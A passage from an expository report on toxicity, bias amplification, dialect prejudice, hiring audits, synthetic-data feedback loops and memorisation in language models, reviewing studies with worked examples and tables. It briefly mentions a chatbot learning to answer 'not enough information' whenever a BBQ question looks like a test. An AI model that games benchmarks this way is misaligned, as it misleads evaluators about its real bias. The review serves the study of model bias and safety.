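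Kini and colleagues suspect that the cause is drift, meaning that the retrained model assigns very different probabilities from the original. Their figures only partly support this. In models with 1.5 billion parameters, distillation and reinforcement learning caused about the same drift on toxicity prompts (357 and 346 on their scale), but across the study distillation raised toxicity much less. The largest model they tested had 14 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the biggest commercial systems.

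A model's measured toxicity can vary widely with the choice of prompts and metric. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 2.6% on Zhang and colleagues' non-toxic prompts and 62.8% on their toxic ones. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports a "toxic ratio" of 39.5% for the same model on prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups.

The number of tries per prompt matters just as much. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual test, uses 10 continuations per prompt. A model with a 3% risk on every try would have a toxicity probability of about 26% on this test, compared with 53% over 25 continuations and 3% over one. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) instead reports the average score from a different classifier, Detoxify. Putting these numbers in one ranking would require rerunning the models.

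### Cleaning the training data

If a model's toxic output comes from its training data, the obvious remedy is to remove toxic text from that data. Gehman and colleagues tried a version of this by continuing GPT-2's pretraining on non-toxic web text, and compared it with methods that change only how the trained model generates text.

| Remedy for GPT-2 | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
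|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 48% |
| Ban a list of offensive words | 81% | 43% |
| Raise the probability of non-toxic words | 80% | 39% |
| More pretraining on non-toxic text | 59% | 23% |
| PPLM, which adjusts the model's internal activity as it writes | 49% | 17% |

Banning words does little to reduce toxicity, since people can be abusive without swearing. PPLM seems to do best, but it took 14 seconds per continuation instead of 0.2, so the researchers gave it only 10 tries per prompt. If all prompts were equally risky, its 17% chance of producing toxic text at least once in 10 tries would rise to about 37% over 25, which is worse than the result of extra pretraining. Real prompts vary in risk, so the true figure is probably lower, but it is uncertain whether PPLM or extra pretraining works better.

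Filtering before pretraining is more thorough, but it wrongly removes some harmless text, and a model that has seen little abuse is worse at recognising it. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes detoxifying the text and training on the result instead. It tests the fluency and variety of the models' output as well as toxicity, because bland or broken sentences can also lower a model's toxicity score.

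Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, questioned whether developers should remove all toxic text in the first place. A model represents a concept roughly as a direction in the space of its internal activity. It has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap, or entanglement, of a concept i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

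where each v is a direction of length one. A value of 0 means that the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and a value of 1 means that it lies along the same line as another. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the one for, say, illness, then pushing the model away from toxicity also damages what it writes about illness. In a toy model, a concept became less entangled as it got more training data.

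The team then trained models with one billion parameters on the same clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They detoxified the models with activation steering, which shifts a model's activity away from the toxicity direction as it writes. Lower is better for all values in this table. The loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text.

| Training data | Steering | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
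|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Training on toxic data made the model more toxic if left untreated, but less toxic after treatment. Weak steering achieved this with almost no loss of general ability, while strong steering caused a much larger loss. Toxic data also helped preference training, with toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts falling from 29.7 to 13.0, but it barely helped ordinary fine-tuning on good answers (28.0 to 25.8).

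This does not mean that developers should add toxic text to their training data. When it made up more than about 10% of the data, toxicity after steering began to rise again, and Li and colleagues say developers would have to find the right amount by experiment. Their models were also tiny by current standards. The benefit depends on someone applying the steering, and anyone who ran the model without it would get more toxic output.

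### Steering the model as it writes

A developer can also leave the weights alone and adjust each prediction. DExperts, the method that Surana and colleagues tested, uses two extra models, an "expert" fine-tuned on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" fine-tuned on toxic ones. For each possible next token, the software combines three probabilities:

P(token) ∝ P_base × (P_expert / P_anti)^α

The symbol ∝ means that the software rescales the results to add up to one, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose the base model gives "idiot" and "friend" a probability of 0.10 each. The expert gives them 0.02 and 0.15, and the anti-expert gives them 0.20 and 0.05. With α = 1.5, the setting in the study, the values before rescaling are 0.10 × 0.1^1.5, or about 0.003, for "idiot" and 0.10 × 3^1.5, or about 0.52, for "friend". This makes "friend" about 160 times as probable as "idiot".

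Surana and colleagues found that with DExperts, every GPT-2 continuation in their RealToxicityPrompts sample scored below 0.5 for toxicity on Perspective. On ToxiGen, whose hateful statements mostly avoid slurs, 98.5% of continuations did. They attribute the difference to DExperts being weaker against subtle hate, but it might also reflect the longer continuations they allowed on ToxiGen (30 tokens instead of 20). The 98.5% may well be too high, because Perspective often misses subtle hate. DExperts also increased the time per continuation from 0.2 to two seconds, which is a drawback for a chatbot that has to answer customers quickly.

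### Preference training and what it leaves behind

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a form of preference training that uses pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. It reduces toxic output, but the evidence suggests that the ability to produce such output stays in the model's weights.

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) compares GPT-2 before and after DPO. The weights had hardly changed, including those that promote toxic words, and the researchers could still make the model produce toxic text by using those weights directly. DPO had made many tiny changes elsewhere, which together kept the model from activating the toxic weights.

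DPO reduces toxicity mostly through changes spread widely across the network, rather than by suppressing a small set of "toxic neurons", as an early explanation held. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tested that explanation by setting the toxic neurons of an untreated model to their post-DPO activity and leaving everything else unchanged. This produced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. The result doesn't show that DPO erases anything from the model.

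Later studies also point towards suppression. Kini and colleagues' models became more toxic after training meant to improve their reasoning, which is easier to explain if the abuse was already there. Wang and colleagues repaired one misaligned model with correct code and another with correct health advice. Both stopped giving malicious answers, but the model trained on health advice still wrote more insecure code. The researchers think unrelated good examples mainly stop the bad behaviour from spreading and don't remove what the model originally learned.

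This hardly matters for the pharmacy, because customers see only what the chatbot writes. It matters much more for open-weight models, because anyone can train them further and may remove the suppression without meaning to.

### Output classifiers

The last remedy is a separate classifier that checks each answer before the customer sees it. If it detects abuse, the software blocks the answer or has the model generate another. The pharmacy can add a classifier without retraining the model, and it catches abuse that got past the other measures.

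The main drawback of filtering answers with a classifier is false alarms, which can outnumber correct blocks because toxic answers are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are toxic, and the classifier blocks 90% of those and 1% of the harmless ones. It would block 90 toxic answers and 99 harmless ones, so more than half of the blocked answers would be harmless. Surana and colleagues also cite work in which two such classifiers, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard, often classified hateful metaphors as harmless.

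### Perspective API and its closure

Most of the figures above depend on Perspective, which will close on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw explains that demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen, and that it won't directly help users move to another.

In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of these papers and to filter training data in 29. Hartmann and colleagues argue that Perspective was never fit for such a central role.

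Jigsaw retrained Perspective without telling users which version had produced a score. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, 2023) reports that rescoring GPT-3's original continuations lowered their expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts from 0.75 to 0.62, although the text was the same. Rescoring the outputs of 37 models in a public benchmark moved one model from 34th place to 23rd. A researcher who compared a new model with published scores for an old one could therefore have reported a change in Perspective as progress in the model.

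Researchers also drew conclusions that Perspective couldn't support. Jigsaw counts a comment as toxic if it is rude or unreasonable enough to drive others out of the conversation, but some studies treated the tool's toxicity score as a measure of hate speech, political incivility or the safety of a language model. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers compared Perspective with human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress, its F1 score never rose above 0.33. (F1 combines the share of true cases that a classifier finds with the share of the cases it flags that are correct, and a perfect classifier scores 1.) Perspective also reads only the first 501 characters of a text, so an insult at the end of a long chatbot reply may not affect the score.

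The most serious criticism is that testing becomes circular when a developer uses Perspective both to filter the training data and to grade the model. If Perspective misses politely worded contempt for immigrants, the contempt stays in the data and the model learns it. Perspective then misses it again in the model's output, and the model gets a good score. An independent grader might catch the error. Hartmann and colleagues support this argument with examples from the literature, but they don't measure how much this circularity has inflated safety scores.

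Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective against their own judgement and agreed with it on 88% of 100 web documents and 80% of 100 GPT-2 outputs. That is decent for a free tool, though it was less accurate on machine-written text, which it was later used to score. Hartmann and colleagues add that it detected hate speech better than academic models in realistic tests, and that its faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published more about it than commercial rivals did about their own tools.

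### Implicit hate, other languages and disagreement

Implicit hate conveys contempt without slurs or threats, for example by saying that a group is poor because it doesn't value education. A classifier that relies on offensive words will tend to pass such a sentence but flag a victim who quotes a slur. This weakness probably matters more now than in 2020. Developers have trained models heavily to avoid explicit abuse, so a larger share of the remaining toxic text is likely to be the implicit kind that Perspective misses.

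Errors also differ between languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that Perspective scored at 0.10, while it scored the same insult in English at 0.97. *Toxic Bias* (2023) reports that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. A chatbot that is equally toxic in Hindi and German could therefore look safer in Hindi.

Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026), in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, report that models tend to be more toxic in languages with less training data. They add that translating text into English before scoring it doesn't solve the measurement problem, because a translation can add or hide an insult. Remedies can also be fragile across languages. In one study they describe, fine-tuning a model on a small set of toxic text in one language weakened its safety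 in others. For RTP-LX, a version of RealToxicityPrompts in 28 languages, native speakers adapt the prompts and label the harms, which is slower but avoids relying on a single English-centred score.

Even within one language, people disagree about what is toxic. A joke between friends may offend a stranger, and a group may use a slur for itself that it would not accept from others. If half of the annotators find a sentence offensive, a single yes-or-no label hides the split. Jigsaw did not document who its annotators were, so outsiders cannot tell whether their backgrounds explain the tool's errors. *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling* (2026) tries to account for disagreement by asking a language model to judge the same text from the viewpoints of different kinds of people, then combining the answers. The model may not represent those people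 accurately, especially if it has learned stereotypes about them.

The available replacements have some of the same faults. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's own datasets and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the company may change the model behind it, as Jigsaw did. *TriEval* (2026) uses a language model instead of Perspective to judge the output, so its results depend on that model's version and instructions. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open-weight classifiers with a fixed version. They have also published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, so researchers can compare new tools with Perspective after it closes.

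## Bias amplification: how models strengthen stereotypes in their data

A thank-you note that calls a nurse "she" would pass a toxicity filter, and it should, because the note is polite and most nurses are women. Amplification would show only across many generated notes, if they referred to nurses as women more often than the training data does.

Suppose 70% of nurses in the training data are "she" and 30% are "he", and the model learns these proportions exactly. Sampling at a temperature of 1 reproduces this split. A temperature of 0.5 raises "she" to 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84%, and always choosing the most likely word makes every nurse "she".

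Groups with a smaller share of the data shrink proportionally more. At the first setting, men fall from 30% of nurses to 16%, while women in a job where they make up 20% of the data fall to 6%. At the second setting, the output includes no men in the first job and no women in the second.

van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, found something close to the last case in practice. They had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium invent more than 1.5 million profiles of US workers in 41 occupations. At default settings, the models mostly gave each occupation a single gender. Race was distorted too. Compared with official labour statistics, White workers were underrepresented by 31 percentage points and Hispanic workers overrepresented by 17, and nearly all the housekeepers were Hispanic. (Some of the White shortfall may come from the way people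 are counted. The statistics can list one person as both White and Hispanic, and the models assigned two categories much less often.)

These figures show that the models exaggerate gender imbalances in the real workforce, but not whether they exaggerate those in their training data, which might itself describe 95% of nurses as women.

### Two measures of amplification

Most later work builds on a measure from image recognition. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, studied a model that labels photographs with an activity and the person doing it. For each activity, they calculated a bias score:

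b(cooking, woman) = images of women cooking / images of women or men cooking

The score was 0.66 in the training images and 0.84 in the model's labels for new images, so the model had amplified the link between women and cooking by 0.18. To summarise a whole model, they averaged this difference over all activities, using for each one the gender that the training data favours:

Mean amplification = (1/number of activities) × Σ (b in predictions − b in training data)

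Mean amplification over 212 verbs was 0.050. It was 0.072 for verbs that were already at least 70% male or female, so the strongest stereotypes grew most. The cause is probably similar to always choosing the most likely word. If a model can't determine whether a blurred cook is a man or a woman, it will be right more often if it predicts "woman" every time. Zhao and colleagues reduced the problem by adjusting the predictions as a group until each activity's gender ratio was close to the ratio in the training data. This cut mean amplification by 40.5% with almost no loss of accuracy.

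Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found three flaws in the measure. It counts only positive links between a group and an activity, does not adjust for how common each group is overall, and does not separate two kinds of error.

Ovens illustrate the second flaw. In one image collection, men appeared in 56% of the pictures with an oven. Because this is more than half, the 2017 measure counts ovens as a male object. But men appeared in about 71% of all the pictures, so ovens were linked to women. The model then labelled even fewer of the people with ovens as men, which strengthened the stereotype, but the measure recorded a 0.10 reduction in bias.

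The third flaw concerns direction. A model can let the job influence the gender (it reads "nurse" and writes "she") or let the gender influence the job (it reads about a woman in a hospital and calls her a nurse). Wang and Russakovsky measure these separately. For a group a and a task t, such as a job or an activity, the change is

Task to group: Δ = P(model says a, given t) − P(a, given t, in the data)

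Group to task: Δ = P(model says t, given a) − P(t, given a, in the data)

They keep the sign of Δ if a and t occur together more often than chance would predict, reverse it if less often, and average over all pairs. In the nurse example at temperature 0.5, "she" contributes 0.84 − 0.70 = 0.14 and "he" contributes −(0.16 − 0.30) = 0.14, so the average is 0.14.

It helps to separate guessing a person's sex from their occupation and guessing their occupation from their sex, because the two errors need different remedies. A pharmacy could stop its chatbot from guessing a nurse's sex by having it write "the nurse" throughout, but this wouldn't stop the chatbot from mistaking a woman doctor for a nurse.

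Bias amplification is also hard to measure in text, because a sentence with a blank has no single correct answer. Wang and Russakovsky tested FitBERT, a model that fills in blanks, on jobs and pronouns. They kept its outputs fixed and changed only the baseline.

| Baseline | Measured amplification, job to pronoun |
|---|---|
| "He" and "she" equally common | +0.137 |
| "He", "she" and "they" equally common | +0.091 |
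| Counts from English Wikipedia | +0.037 |
| US labour statistics | −0.125 |

Whether the same model amplifies or reduces bias depends on the baseline. Only the comparison in the Wikipedia row comes close to measuring amplification in the strict sense, because Wikipedia was part of the model's training data.

An amplification score of zero isn't proof of fairness either, because a model can match unfair data perfectly. Wang and Russakovsky found almost no amplification in COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, even though the share of people it wrongly labelled high-risk differed greatly between two racial groups.

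### How preference training narrows the output

Preference training can build amplification into the weights, partly through its penalty for drifting from a reference model. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that the trained model combines the reference model's leanings with the annotators' preferences, instead of matching the annotators alone. For two possible answers and a penalty of strength β,

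new odds = reference odds × (annotator odds)^(1/β)

Suppose the reference model calls 70% of nurses "she", which is odds of 7 to 3, and annotators prefer the version with "she" 70% of the time. With a penalty of β = 1, the new odds are 49 to 9, so the trained model calls 84% of nurses "she". With a weaker penalty of β = 0.5, the share rises to about 93%. Replacing the usual penalty with others from the same mathematical family doesn't remove the effect. In the extreme case, which the paper calls preference collapse, the minority answer disappears.

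If annotators have no preference between the two versions, the share stays at 70%, so the mechanism requires them to favour the more common version at least slightly. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators tend to prefer text that the base model finds more probable, even when the alternatives are equally correct, and collecting more of their judgements doesn't fix this. Narrowing is not inevitable, according to the same paper, because some combinations of model and data give output that is too varied.

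*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a severe case in which models asked to choose evenly among several options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. For some choices, the models favoured one option by more than 14 in log-odds, or more than a million to one. Even a temperature of 2 would leave the odds at about 1,100 to one. Telling a pharmacy's chatbot to vary a nurse's sex may therefore not work, and it would be safer for ordinary software to draw the sex at random and put it in the prompt.

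### More women, in the same order

The newest gender results appear to conflict with amplification, because trained chatbots often write about too many women. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) tested OLMo 3, a model with public training data, at four stages: pretraining only, fine-tuning on example answers, preference training, and training on tasks with checkable results. At each stage, the model wrote stories about workers in 15 occupations from prompts that didn't specify the worker's gender, and a second model classified the main character's gender.

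The odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after fine-tuning as in the pretrained model, 2.77 times as high after preference training and 3.14 times as high after the last stage. Women were overrepresented relative to US labour statistics except in the most male-dominated jobs, but the differences between jobs still followed stereotypes.

A regression that van der Linden and colleagues use helps to separate these two effects. On a scale of log-odds, it is roughly

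model's share of women = α + β × real share of women

Here α is a shift that applies to every job, and β measures exaggeration. If β is above 1, jobs with many women get even more and jobs with few get even fewer. (This β is unrelated to the penalty in preference training.) With two options, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 doubles the log-odds and so doubles β. Training that multiplies the odds by the same factor for every job changes only α.

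Multiplying the odds that a worker is a woman by 3.14 in every job, for example, would raise women from 20% to 44% of engineers and from 70% to 88% of nurses. Engineering would become more balanced and nursing less balanced, but nursing would still have the larger share of women. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) found this pattern in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The models wrote many female characters, but their ranking of jobs from most male to most female matched people's stereotypes better than it matched labour statistics.

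Nobody has fully explained the shift towards women. It may come from deliberate correction by developers. Gadhia and colleagues searched OLMo 3's fine-tuning data and found only 7.7% more female words than male ones, which they consider too small a difference to explain the shift. Most of the 15 occupations were mainly male in that data.

They also cite a study of an earlier OLMo model that compared its output with its pretraining text. The pretrained model amplified the gender bias in that text, and instruction tuning only partly reduced it. This is better evidence of amplification than any comparison with labour statistics, but few other models could be tested this way.

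### Dialect prejudice

Training can also remove a prejudice where people look for it and leave it elsewhere. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners judge speakers of different dialects. The researchers gave 12 model versions tweets in African American English and in standard American English, including 2,019 pairs with the same meaning. The prompts, which never mentioned race, had the models complete sentences such as "A person who says this tends to be…", and the researchers compared the probabilities of different adjectives.

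For African American English, the top adjectives included "dirty", "lazy" and "stupid". When the prompts explicitly mentioned African Americans, GPT-4 favoured words like "passionate" and "intelligent". The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the dialect speakers and 62.1% of the others. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for dialect speakers and 22.8% for the others.

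Hofmann and colleagues then compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had been trained on human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the adjectives the models associated with African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05. For the dialect, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, which was not a statistically significant change. Among the other models, larger versions understood the dialect better but showed more prejudice against its speakers. The feedback comparison used only one pair of models, which may have differed in other ways, so the later studies of newer models are important.

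The suggested explanation is that developers recognise open racism and filter it out, but few people notice prejudice against a dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American English makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets, partly because of filtering. Reward models also tend to give text in this dialect lower scores, which would steer preference training against it.

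Hofmann and colleagues describe the hidden stereotypes as more negative than any that experiments have recorded in people, including a study from 1933. This is consistent with amplification but does not establish it, because the comparison is with what people told researchers. Anonymous web posts may be far worse than survey answers, in which case the models might only be reproducing the stereotypes in those posts.

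*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on the same 2,019 pairs with Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4-series model. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. Tweets in the dialect got worse ratings, and the gap grew when a model rated both versions side by side. This is a concern for hiring, where software often ranks applicants against each other.

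Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in increased the bias further. Kondapally and colleagues say this contradicts the earlier finding, but the two tests differ. Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group, and developers have trained models to discuss racial groups politely. A dialect label names no group and may just draw attention to the grammar.

Kondapally and colleagues also fine-tuned models to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced the gap for some traits when a model rated tweets one at a time, but the improvement did not hold consistently in side-by-side ratings.

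### Audits of hiring decisions

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) reports the broadest of these tests, which covered 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. In one experiment, the models answered 39 yes-or-no questions about people in 211 short biographies, where only the first name changed. In another, they judged matched texts in standard and African American English. The effect size is the difference in how often the model answered yes.

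All 19 models rated people with Black-associated names more hireable than those with White-associated names, by an average of 3.1 percentage points, and those with Arab names more hireable by 7.6 points. But when dialect was tested, all 19 rated the writer of the African American English text less hireable, by an average of 30.5 points. They were also 17.9 points less likely on average to call the writer intelligent. An employer who audited a model by swapping names would find a slight preference for minority applicants and might miss the much larger penalty for writing in African American English.

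Törnberg suggests that developers used training to correct the form of discrimination that auditors check most often. The pattern is consistent with this explanation, but the study did not test versions of the models from before that training, so it can't confirm the cause.

The largest gap, 77.4 points, was on whether a text sounded professional. This gap is also the hardest to interpret, because a model might be applying a convention about formal writing that many employers share. The gaps in hireability and intelligence are easier to interpret. The dialect experiment used only 15 introductions for these questions, all written for the study with many dialect features, so real applications would probably show smaller gaps. Several name effects were tiny. Eighteen of the 19 models rated people with Black-associated names as more aggressive, but by just 1.2 points on average, and the difference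 was statistically significant in only one model.

*Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) examined gender bias in which job applicants models would call back. Most models tended to recommend women for lower-paid jobs. The wage gap ranged from about 9% (9 log points) in Llama 3.1 to about 57% (84 log points) in Ministral. Llama 3 instead recommended women for jobs that paid about 16% more (15 log points). The wording of the advertisements explained nearly half of the variation in callbacks. Gadhia and colleagues cite another audit, JobFair, in which commercial models that ranked CVs consistently favoured women.

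In these results, bias varies from model to model. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 come from the same company and differ by 24 log points in opposite directions. An employer would need to test the exact version it uses, on the decision it plans to make, and test again after an update.

### StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and BBQ

Developers more often test for bias with published benchmarks. StereoSet measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped continuation of a text to an anti-stereotyped one, and includes a third, unrelated option to test the model's basic language ability. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of nearly identical sentences, one more stereotypical than the other, and measures the share of pairs in which the model gives the more stereotypical sentence the higher probability. On both benchmarks, an ideal model would favor the stereotype 50% of the time.

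BBQ tests whether a model's answers to questions rely on stereotypes. A typical item might say that a man and a woman who work at a hospital were waiting for a lift, and ask which of them was the nurse. The right answer is that there isn't enough information. A second version supplies the missing information, to check whether the model still gives the stereotyped answer when the evidence contradicts it.

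Critics doubt that these scores measure what their names suggest. The two sentences in a pair can differ in more than the stereotype. If one mentions "women" and the other "men", a model may rate the first as more likely because its phrasing is more common. An ideal average score can also hide strong biases in opposite directions. On BBQ, a chatbot can learn to answer "not enough information" whenever a question looks like a test. That habit does not prevent bias in hiring software, which has to choose a candidate.

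*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) shows how much measured bias depends on the test. It scored 16 reward models on StereoSet and on WinoGender, which compares versions of a sentence about a worker with different pronouns. Six showed no measurable gender preference on WinoGender, but three of those significantly preferred gender stereotypes on StereoSet. Overall, 12 of the 16 preferred the stereotype on StereoSet, and none preferred the opposite.

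The two tests may disagree because they measure different parts of the regression above. A model that prefers "she" for nurses and "he" for engineers can have no overall lean towards either gender, so its shift is zero even though its stereotypes are strong. A developer who reported only the shift would be accurate but would mislead readers about the stereotypes.

None of these tests predicts hiring decisions reliably. CrowS-Pairs depends on words that name a group, and the dialect studies found their largest effects without any such words. A good score mainly rules out some obvious failures. A company that wants to know whether its model treats applicants fairly would learn more by testing it on matched CVs, presented side by side if the model will be used to compare applicants that way.

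### Training on text that models wrote

Output that amplifies stereotypes can become training data. As chatbots write more of the web, developers collect some of their text by accident. Some developers, such as the K2 Team, also generate training text on purpose.

Suppose that, in the nurse example, each new model learns only from the previous model's output, sampled at a temperature of 0.5. The share of "she" rises from 70% to 84%, then 97%, then 99.9% over three rounds. At a temperature of 0.9 it grows much more slowly, reaching 81% after five rounds. At 1 the share has no tendency to rise or fall, but it can still drift by chance. If one round happens to contain no male nurses, later models have no examples of them to learn from.

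Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested such a loop with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model. They trained it on 27,752 biographies written by people, evenly divided among 28 professions. They then had the model write its own versions, trained it on those, and repeated the cycle for five rounds. In the "seeded" version, the model was given the first 30 tokens of a real biography and generated the rest at a temperature of 0.9, so about half of the text was synthetic. In the "few-shot" version, it generated whole biographies from three examples.

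To measure bias, they had the model read real biographies and choose between two professions, such as nurse and physician. The equal-opportunity gap compares how often the model recognises men and women in their true profession:

Gap = √( (1/28) × Σ (men's accuracy − women's accuracy)² )

The table also includes perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question, on which guessing scores about 25%. The control was trained repeatedly on the human biographies alone.

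| Round | Perplexity, seeded | MMLU, seeded | CrowS-Pairs stereotype rate, seeded | Gap, seeded | Gap, few-shot | Gap, human-only control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.07 | 42.14 | 57.81% | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 |
| 1 | 13.60 | 41.97 | 61.25% | 15.84 | 16.36 | 12.57 |
| 2 | 12.83 | 39.54 | 56.87% | 15.37 | 18.82 | 11.31 |
| 3 | 12.07 | 35.54 | 57.19% | 15.90 | 15.64 | 12.44 |
| 4 | 11.47 | 33.82 | 59.06% | 20.37 | 13.93 | 12.57 |
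| 5 | 10.55 | 32.08 | 55.63% | 19.38 | 13.45 | – |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias can grow before the usual signs of damage appear. In the seeded version, the gap rose from 13.18 to 19.38 while perplexity improved from 16.07 to 10.55.

The improvement in perplexity is less impressive than it looks, because it was measured in each round on that round's own training text. Model-written biographies are more predictable than human ones, so perplexity could improve without the model getting any better at predicting human text. Meanwhile, the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by ten points. After one round the gap had widened and MMLU had barely moved, which supports the idea that the gap gives an early warning. But the gap grew most in round 4, when MMLU had already fallen a long way.

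Other results are also mixed. The CrowS-Pairs stereotype rate ended slightly lower than it began, but bias doubled on SoFA, another likelihood-based test. In the few-shot version, the gap rose to 18.82 and then returned almost to its starting point. This may not be a recovery, because the MMLU score had by then fallen to 24.63, about the level of guessing, and a model that gets worse at recognising everyone can treat men and women more equally.

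The results vary by profession. In the seeded version, the model's recognition rate for female nurses was 9 points higher than for male nurses at the start and 43 points higher by round 5. Nurses and attorneys together account for about two-thirds of the rise in the sum of squared gaps. Proskurina and colleagues also list interior designers among the professions with growing bias, although that gap fell from 30 points at the start to 21 at the end.

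Some of this is probably noise. In a variant where every round began from a fresh model, the nurse gap went from 8 points to 49 and then to 12 in consecutive rounds. Wang and Russakovsky had warned that fairness scores can vary greatly between equally accurate training runs and urged researchers to report error ranges, which this study's tables lack.

The study's best evidence comes from its control, in which training on human biographies lowered the MMLU score nearly as much, to 34.57, but the gap stayed between 11 and 13. Synthetic text therefore seems to have widened the gap, at least for a while, in one very small model.

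Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, reached a different conclusion with Google's Gemma-2-2b-it. They gave the model 50 instructions, had it write five new ones from each, and repeated this for three generations. On a measure based on the meaning of the text, a low starting bias rose from 0.080 to 0.109, and a medium one fell from 0.180 to 0.134. They conclude that the text drifts towards the model's own bias level, which they put at 0.11 to 0.13.

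The high-bias run fits the pattern less well. Its measured bias fell from 0.273 to 0.203 over three generations, so at best it was still approaching that level. A simpler measure, which counts stereotyped pairings of pronouns and jobs, rose in the low-bias and medium-bias runs and hardly changed in the high-bias one.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Kattamuri and colleagues never retrained Gemma. Its weights stayed fixed, so its own bias did too, and that would pull the text towards one level of bias. Retraining can change that level. The Gemma study applies to a company that reuses a chatbot's output as prompts, while the Qwen study is closer to the situation of a company that trains its next model on that output.

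Mixing in human data should slow the loop. If half of the training text in the nurse example always comes from the original human data, the share of "she" in the combined data settles at about 83% instead of approaching 100%. This doesn't restore the original proportions, and the model's own output, still sampled at a temperature of 0.5, would be about 96% "she".

*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reviews theoretical work with similar results. Replacing all real data with synthetic data in each generation eventually destroys variety, whatever the model's size, while adding synthetic data to the accumulated real data keeps training stable. The paper also cites an argument that speakers of less common languages and marginalised communities may suffer earlier because their text is already rare.

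However, a stable model can still be unfair. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on human biographies with between 0% and 50% synthetic ones. At every proportion, adding synthetic biographies made the model better at recognising men's professions and worse at recognising women's. The model also recommended higher salaries for both sexes, but the increase was larger for men.

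The researchers deliberately biased much of this synthetic text to trace how different kinds of bias spread. They also tried biographies from a neutral prompt that did not mention gender or balance the sexes. Those biographies produced the widest disparities in hiring recommendations.

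## Training-data leakage: what models memorise and how it comes out

Memorisation concerns details that appear in only one or a few documents, unlike stereotypes, which come from patterns that many documents share. Suppose the pharmacy fine-tunes its chatbot on old customer emails. The model can learn from thousands of them that a complaint about a late parcel usually ends with a request for a refund. But the other emails won't help it predict that one customer's phone number ends in 4471.

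If a phone number has nine random digits, a model that has learned only what phone numbers look like gives the right one a probability of one in a billion. The model can do better only by storing the digits, and the training objective rewards it for doing so. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, tested this explanation with made-up files on job applicants. An unstated rule determined each applicant's number from six details in the file, and the researchers varied how hard the rule was. They then tested the model's memory by giving it only the applicant's name and ID. The model learned easy rules within a few passes over the data and memorised almost nothing, but when the rule was too hard to find, it memorised which number went with each name and ID.

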